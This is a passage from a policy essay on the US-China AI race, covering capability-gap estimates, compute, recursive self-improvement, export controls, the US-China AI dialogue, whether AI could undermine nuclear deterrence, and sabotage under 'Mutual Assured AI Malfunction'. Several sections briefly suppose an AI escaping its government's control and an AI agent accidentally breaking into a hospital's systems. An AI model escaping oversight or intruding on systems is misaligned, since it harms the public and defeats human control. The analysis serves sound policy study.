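Epoch's estimate of four months and AISI's of four to seven do not measure the general gap between the United States and China. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. AISI tested only cyber skills and warned readers not to draw conclusions about others. Even on cyber, its range does not cover every result. In a simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek's model did worse than an American model that was seven months older and was not the best of its time. CAISI's estimate comes closest to a national comparison, but CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments. All of these estimates leave out models that developers have built but not released.

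A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability. Epoch's average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. CAISI's scale is easier to interpret, because every 200 points triple the odds that a model will solve a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

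Other measures make the gap look tiny. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3 percent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, based on a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

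The Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the model overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Kimi K3 beat several leading American models in one general ranking. But when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested its cyber skills, they found it significantly below the newest frontier models, and The Decoder described the margin on offensive tasks as wide. Both results can be right, but a government worried about an attack would have more reason to care about the cyber tests.

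### Computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, or about 94 percent of the two countries' combined total. This figure is only approximate, because Heffernan uses the same ratio for training alone, a narrower measure.

Spending is less lopsided. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major companies, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. A national count of chips may also understate what Chinese developers can use, because some can access American chips in third countries.

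### How fast AI is improving

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time by AISI and the American developer Anthropic are closer to four months.

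The shorter the doubling time, the more a given lead widens the gap in the length of tasks that models can handle. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a leader who is six months ahead has models that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's. The ratio is 2.8 with a doubling time of four months and 4.2 with one of 89 days.

METR has warned against relying too heavily on these figures. A correction in March 2026 lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at about that level. The horizon is therefore a poor measure of whether progress has sped up since then.

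Developers' own figures suggest that AI is doing much more of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

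Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the effect on speed. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, and these methods produce better AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

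- The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set this at 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate this at 6.5.

One more ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when it was doubtful that they made staff more productive at all. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point. At the 15 percent threshold, the same 16 points would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

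They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the threshold further away. But the threshold is uncertain. They cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the feedback would already be strong enough, so their result is best read as showing that it is probably not strong enough yet.

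### What none of this measures

To apply the formal models, a government would need to know how a lead in AI changes its chance of winning a war, or at least how it changes national wealth, and test scores don't measure either effect.

The economic evidence suggests that the link has been weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, even though AI models improved enormously in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

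These measurements cannot settle whether a lead in AI could become military dominance. Cyber tests are more relevant to military power, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a state also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units to turn a better model into a drone force. In the earlier worked example, a sudden fall of a little over 8 percentage points in a state's chance of winning could be enough to make war rational, but the measurements don't show whether an eight-month gap between models corresponds to a fall of 1 point or 40.

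### How a six-month lead could grow

CFR suggests that the American lead may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerates rapidly, even a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power.

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and both have been progressing at the same speed. The leader's AI then doubles the speed of that country's research. If we count progress in months of work at the old speed, the leader now makes two months of progress every month and the follower still makes one.

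| Months after the speed-up | Gap in months of progress | Gap measured by release dates | Gap in months of progress if the follower copies half of the leader's extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 24 | 30 | 15 | 18 |

The usual way of measuring a gap would miss the change at first. After six months the true gap has doubled, but the follower still appears to be six months behind because it is only just matching the models the leader had when the speed-up began. A government that relied on published comparisons would find out late, with less time to negotiate or respond in other ways.

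Theft could shrink the gap much more abruptly than copying. If the follower stole the leader's newest model after 12 months, the gap in models would fall from 18 months to zero. If it stole a model the leader had finished three months earlier, the gap would fall to 6 months. In either case, the gap would then grow again unless the follower could use the stolen model to speed up its own research as much as the leader does.

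Copying already seems to matter a great deal. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a similar lead from compute. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 18 points, which the best models would take around 15 months to gain at Epoch's recent trend of about 14 points a year.

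ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if it could not follow closely. It calls following closely "drafting", a term from cycling, because distillation is only one of the benefits. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, read published research or obtain secrets through spies. ChinaTalk draws on the Institute for Progress's work, so its estimate is not really independent confirmation.

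A leader could cut off distillation by keeping its best models for internal use. Its models would then be harder to copy just as its lead was growing fastest. Copying is a peaceful alternative to attack for the country behind, so closing it off could make the shift in power larger and harder to accept.

### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This resembles the hassling that Schram analysed, but it is peaceful. But which country is declining depends on the forecast. If China's overall power is growing, export controls let the United States slow that growth. If the United States is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, China is the declining state, and the controls make its position worse.

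The export controls have probably contributed to China's shortage of computing power, although American companies' much higher spending would have created a large gap anyway. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the best American models. American critics accuse Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand, and of using distillation. Heffernan notes that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. By late November 2026 the pressure seemed to be increasing. Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, a crackdown on distillation and other problems could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

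China has responded mainly by developing its own chips, following American methods and objecting in negotiations. This is some evidence that a state will tolerate a rival's attempts to slow it down. But the gap is only a few months, and Chinese leaders may well expect to close it, so their response does not show what they would do about a lead they thought was permanent.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

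In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Bauschard summarises it, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he argues, those projects could pull ahead and put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation.

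On the estimates above, his rule would allow a slowdown of perhaps four to eight months. ChinaTalk argues that a longer one is possible. If drafting saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies held back new models for an extra six, the Chinese would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, so the lead might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a rough estimate of how much drafting helps.

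A slower race would make the shift in power more gradual, which makes peace easier in the formal models. But Amodei's rule is designed to preserve an American lead, and it gives China no assurance about how the United States would use that lead. Bauschard objects that China could see an overwhelming lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out.

The companies responded more favorably than the governments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to do the same. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI supported some kind of slowdown, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to agree to it.

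### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have been trying to talk about AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The export controls probably added to this distrust.

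Later that year the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it a dialogue on "AI", but both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

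The United States and China left most details of their AI incident channel open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

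On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the US and China also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two countries had still not finished setting up the alert channel.

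A working channel could prevent some wars caused by misjudgement. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick and honest warning might keep China from treating the break-in as an attack. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue could build confidence, but that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The agreement does not limit how fast either country builds AI or how it may use a lead, so it does little to solve the commitment problem.

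## Whether AI could give one state decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival

Test scores do not measure how much a lead in AI would change what each side could win by fighting. Between nuclear powers, that depends mostly on whether the state ahead in AI could escape retaliation. A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can retaliate even after an enemy has struck first. While the rival keeps that ability, a war over the rival's survival would be ruinous for both sides. If AI let the leading state eliminate that ability, the shift in power would be enormous, and the leading state would suffer much less harm in a war.

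### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI could give one state decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival. Under what they call "subnuclear dominance", one state becomes far stronger than its rivals, but their nuclear weapons still deter it. Under a "strategic monopoly", those weapons no longer deter it, and it can dictate terms. AI might make this possible by pinpointing every mobile missile launcher, or by perfecting a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike. They also allow for weapons that nobody has yet imagined, and expect AI chips to become a source of economic power.

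Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar claims in *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument, describes superintelligence compressing a century of military research into years. It compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years produced a rout.

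If a century of research took five years, a six-month lead would equal 10 years of progress at the old pace, and a one-year lead would equal 20. But the lead would be in designs, whereas the coalition that beat Iraq had already built its weapons and trained with them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

The attacker might not need nuclear weapons to disarm a rival. *The three main doctrines* raises the possibility of cyber-attacks that completely disable retaliation, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts and nuclear weapons before the victim could respond. The Lowy Institute article goes further, claiming that the logic of mutually assured destruction "dissolves" once one state can win the AGI race, but it does not explain how the winner would stop a retaliatory strike.

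### Fearon's reply

Fearon's theory of war underlies most of the argument for preventive attack, but in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that AI would give one state decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while its army is losing, so an invader with far better drones and targeting would still risk losing its own cities.

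Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy. It would need a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. That advantage has not noticeably helped Washington make the Kim regime stop its weapons programme.

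He compares wars in the pre-nuclear world to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose North Korea's leaders would accept a 20 percent risk to stay in power, and the United States would accept a 2 percent risk to remove them. North Korea would prevail in the crisis, even though it would badly lose a war fought without nuclear weapons.

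The auction protects a weaker state only on matters it cares about more than its rival does. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore change what each side can win by fighting. It would have much less effect on whether a nuclear power survives, and states are most tempted to attack preventively when they fear for their survival.

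To overturn this, Fearon argues, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Fearon thinks this would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it would be about 90 percent. An attacker could improve the odds by aiming several missiles at each target, but that would not help if the whole plan relied on one mistaken assumption, such as how to recognise a decoy.

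The attacker would have no way to test which of these figures was right. Operators of an air traffic system, which also has many parts, can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy trying to mislead the attacker.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they went through the targets one by one. Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and underwater drones could follow whatever it found. The defender could jam these sensors or play recordings of a submarine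 through loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attacker's plan.

Mobile launchers are more vulnerable. Loss and Johnson argued earlier, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, that AI could not learn to tell them from ordinary trucks because too few images existed. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has plenty of data, partly because China parades its launchers through Beijing. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or moving the real ones faster.

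Fearon adds that a general can choose routes by tossing a coin in private, and no computer can predict the result without information about the toss. If AI made the oceans transparent, a state could even move missile submarines into a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, raises a stronger objection in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that a disarming strike poses problems of sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many sensors into one picture, that no computer could solve. Even if only three sensors each detect the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the readings. Decoys add more objects, and if a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor, no amount of computing will tell them apart.

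Approximate methods often solve such matching problems well enough in practice, so the mathematics alone does not protect the launchers. Winter-Levy says he may not go as far as Geist. But an approximate answer is a poor basis for a strike that must hit every target. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which makes deception more effective instead of making the battlefield transparent.

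### Missile defence and its cost

A missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one that survives. Each warhead then has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, but if the outcomes are independent, there is still about a 26 percent chance that at least one will.

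Whether that risk is acceptable is a political question, on which Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academic theorists think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, so it hardly matters whether a strike destroys half of a rival's weapons or nine-tenths. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes the second view might threaten its rivals more boldly long before it could disarm them completely.

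At present, defence is much harder than attack. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and weapons that approach from orbit.

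Pimpale (2026) gives the most detailed reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that the requirements for a disarming strike have been physically possible but too expensive to meet, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford satellite constellations that look for submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones to trail them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from the millions to the tens of thousands and so weaken the moral objections to a strike.

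Judging by Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. At two American launch companies, research and administration account for about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, the remaining costs, which include materials and physical labour, would have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale points out that some of these remaining costs also come from engineering work, and that a satellite part costing over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

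He measures the balance by the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons cost the same, but it would still reduce the cost of the $3.5 trillion system to about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford.

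Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. A state could still smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities or send them into ports by underwater drone. Russia is already developing such a drone, Poseidon, and Fearon links this partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, noted that Poseidon would have to avoid defences without human guidance, and that recent progress in AI had made this possible. AI can therefore give states new ways to retaliate as well as block existing ones.

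### Attacking command systems

An attacker could try to stop a rival from ordering the use of its nuclear weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy considers cyber-attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, but the hardest to assess because the vulnerabilities and defences are secret. A cyber-attack might delay a response long enough for missiles to destroy the submarines and launchers.

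Fearon proposes keeping command systems physically separate from outside networks, or "air-gapped", and protecting the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes. He thinks the effects of a cyber-attack would probably be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up with force. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically.

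### Whether countermeasures would come in time

These remedies help only if the rival adopts them soon enough. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to argue that a state might not keep up with an adversary whose AI was rapidly finding new ways to defeat that state's forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept the point and say the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. They add that very rapid progress could create dangerous windows of vulnerability.

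The attacker would also need interceptors and satellites, which take years to deploy. The rival can watch the deployment and respond with netting and decoys, which take little time. A sudden software breakthrough is therefore the more serious danger. If AI made it possible to find launchers in images and signals that a state already collects, nothing visible would change, and the rival might not know that it needed to respond.

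The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent. According to research that Winter-Levy cites, the Navy was good at it from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter. The advantage lasted for years, although the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

Fearon's argument is a stronger reason for the leader not to strike than for the rival to feel safe. If both governments believed that a disarming strike had an 80 percent chance of success, the leader would probably hold back, because a 20 percent chance of losing its cities is far too high. But the rival would have an 80 percent chance of being left defenceless if the leader struck, and might not want to rely on the leader's caution.

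The rival could instead disperse its own nuclear forces, which would usually be safer than attacking the leader's AI and would not require the leader's cooperation or promises. A preventive attack makes sense only if such measures would be too slow or too expensive to sustain. Pimpale thinks they would eventually become too expensive, because the leader could offset each new silo for less than the rival paid to build it. He adds that an attack would have to come before the leader had trained the AI systems that gave it the advantage.

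### Ways around nuclear forces

A state might gain control over a rival without defeating its nuclear forces. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that people have claimed AGI could provide tools to "manipulate and reprogram" a rival's political system. If such tools could put a loyal client in charge, the rival would still have its weapons, but nobody would fire them at the state that had used the tools. Fearon concedes that nuclear forces would not protect against an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He thinks mass persuasion of that sort is fanciful, and that AI propaganda is more likely to make people distrust everyone.

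A state leading in AI might do a great deal of harm through cyber-attacks on banks or power grids without driving its rival to risk nuclear war, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe when the damage is gradual and its source uncertain. Controlling the rival would be harder. Winter-Levy describes the record of coercing nuclear powers through sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda as very mixed at best. If the rival came to believe that such a campaign threatened its government's survival, it could respond by deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war to make the leading state back down.

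### The dangers of restoring retaliation

Fearon concedes that AI might weaken second-strike forces as states now deploy them, and that the arms racing needed to restore them would be expensive and dangerous. A state that sends its launchers out on the road more often will have more accidents. A state that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a press version of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, warns that such a state may also reduce the number of steps needed to launch.

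Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. Automation could preserve a government's ability to retaliate but also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success. He worries more about preemption in a crisis, when each side might strike because it fears the other is about to. Slowly growing fear about AI could make this problem worse even if AI gave neither state a decisive advantage.

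### The economic route

Some writers expect the decisive advantage to come from economic growth. If AI can do most work, the leading country's economy might grow much faster than its rival's and pay for overwhelming military strength. The table uses illustrative growth rates, starting with two equal economies and assuming that the slower one grows by 3 percent a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Time until its economy is twice as large | Time until it is ten times as large | Fall in the rival's share of combined output in the first year |
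|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 years | 35 years | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 3 years | 10 years | 5.8 points |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.5 years | 16 points |

If a state's chance of winning a war equalled its share of combined output, the last column could go straight into the formal model. In the worked example, where war destroyed a fifth of the prize, a first step of a little over 8 percentage points was enough to make war rational. The leader would have to grow by about 44 percent a year to cause a step that large. At 30 percent, still far faster than any large economy has ever grown, the two states could in principle avoid war by bargaining throughout the shift. The leader would also have more wealth to share each year.

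Economic growth takes time to affect military power. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other, and then an army has to learn to use it. Other countries may catch up in the meantime, so Katzke and Futerman think only a sudden leap would be decisive.

Wealth is also of limited use against a nuclear-armed state. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot make it do much against its will. At 30 percent growth, the leader in the table would need about 30 years to gain the same advantage over its rival.

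Growth could nevertheless pay for the projects that Pimpale describes. If both states spent the same share of their income, a state ten times as rich as its rival could spend ten dollars to counter each dollar the rival spent on missiles. The projects would take years, and the rival could see the factories and satellites being built, so bargaining would be easier than after a sudden software breakthrough.

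### What a decisive advantage would require

For a lead in AI to become a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, all of the following would have to be true:

- The leader turns its better AI into working weapons or access to enemy systems before its rival copies or steals the AI.
- Those capabilities stop nearly all nuclear retaliation, including by routes other than missiles, or give the leader control over the people who would order it.
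- They do so faster than the rival can hide, disperse or replace its forces.
- The leader's government trusts capabilities that it has never fully tested, or its rival believes in them enough to give in.
- The leader can turn military superiority into lasting political control, which the United States failed to do in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

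## Expert assessments of whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

A state could attack a rival's AI programme because it overestimated what the programme would achieve. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real capabilities. Leaders would have to decide before anyone could measure those capabilities. Fearon's argument that states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons despite AI therefore does little to prevent an attack unless officials in Washington and Beijing believe it.

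Uncertainty could make those officials either more or less willing to attack. A paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to work out what might lead a government to attack a rival's AI programme. It suggests that doubts about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or close the danger is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the type of attack. A leader who is unsure how dangerous a project is might approve a deniable cyber-attack but refuse to order an air strike.

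### Reasons to expect restraint

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race for AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. They develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support their doubt that China or the United States would fight a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. A July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

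Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence may also reduce the risk of preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they expect officials with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Warning governments about superintelligence could therefore make them more careful with their own systems but also more afraid of each other's.

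This protection might not last. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's best systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate. They point out that the United States accepted such a risk in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is imperfect because President Kennedy knew from spy-plane photographs of the Soviet missiles what he was trying to remove. He also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes many of his advisers had favoured at first. China's nearest equivalent to a blockade today might be to cut off exports of minerals needed for chip-making, which would be far less dangerous than an attack.

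Taiwan makes the situation more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into a war. If war broke out, both sides might attack AI facilities, as Iran did in the Gulf, even if neither had gone to war to stop an AI programme.

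### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is much more likely. MAIM, the regime they describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on it. A state that seeks sole dominance in AI may be able to dominate other states if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of its AI. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

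A promise of restraint would not remove the second fear. Even if the American government sincerely promised never to use superintelligence against China, and found a way to bind itself, the promise would not protect China from an AI that had escaped the government's control.

The means of attack range from covert cyber-attacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, so they believe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They predict that states would sabotage a rival's dangerous bid for AI dominance, and they propose that governments accept this and try to keep the arrangement stable.

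MAIM's name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ in timing. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, when retaliation can no longer save it, so some people doubt that it would follow through. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike while it can still stop its rival, which makes the threat easier to believe. It also means that if the threat fails to deter the rival, the next step is a preventive attack.

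In this respect MAIM resembles the model of Debs and Monteiro, in which the fear of attack keeps a state from arming openly. MAIM works only if the rising state would rather give up its project than risk a rival damaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this, warning in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. A government willing to take that risk might respond to a threat against its data centres by guarding them better, spreading the work over more sites or hurrying to finish.

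### Detection, sabotage and escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded to the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They asked whether rivals could tell that a project was about to cross a dangerous threshold, whether sabotage would stop it, and whether the conflict would escalate.

False alarms are part of the difficulty with detection. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival's project is close to the threshold. Suppose also that intelligence agencies give a warning in 80 percent of the years when it is close and in 10 percent of the years when it is not. Their warnings would then be right only about 30 percent of the time. A government that attacked after every warning would usually hit a project that was not close to the threshold, but if it waited for better evidence, it might fail to stop one that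 was.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, and suggest that AI could help inspectors check a project without revealing its secrets. They pay particular attention to AI research that runs without human researchers, which is sensible. But judging by the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, developers are handing research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which a rival should act. Inspections would help more, although a state that let inspectors in would already have accepted some limits on its programme, so the arrangement would depend on cooperation as well as on the threat of sabotage.

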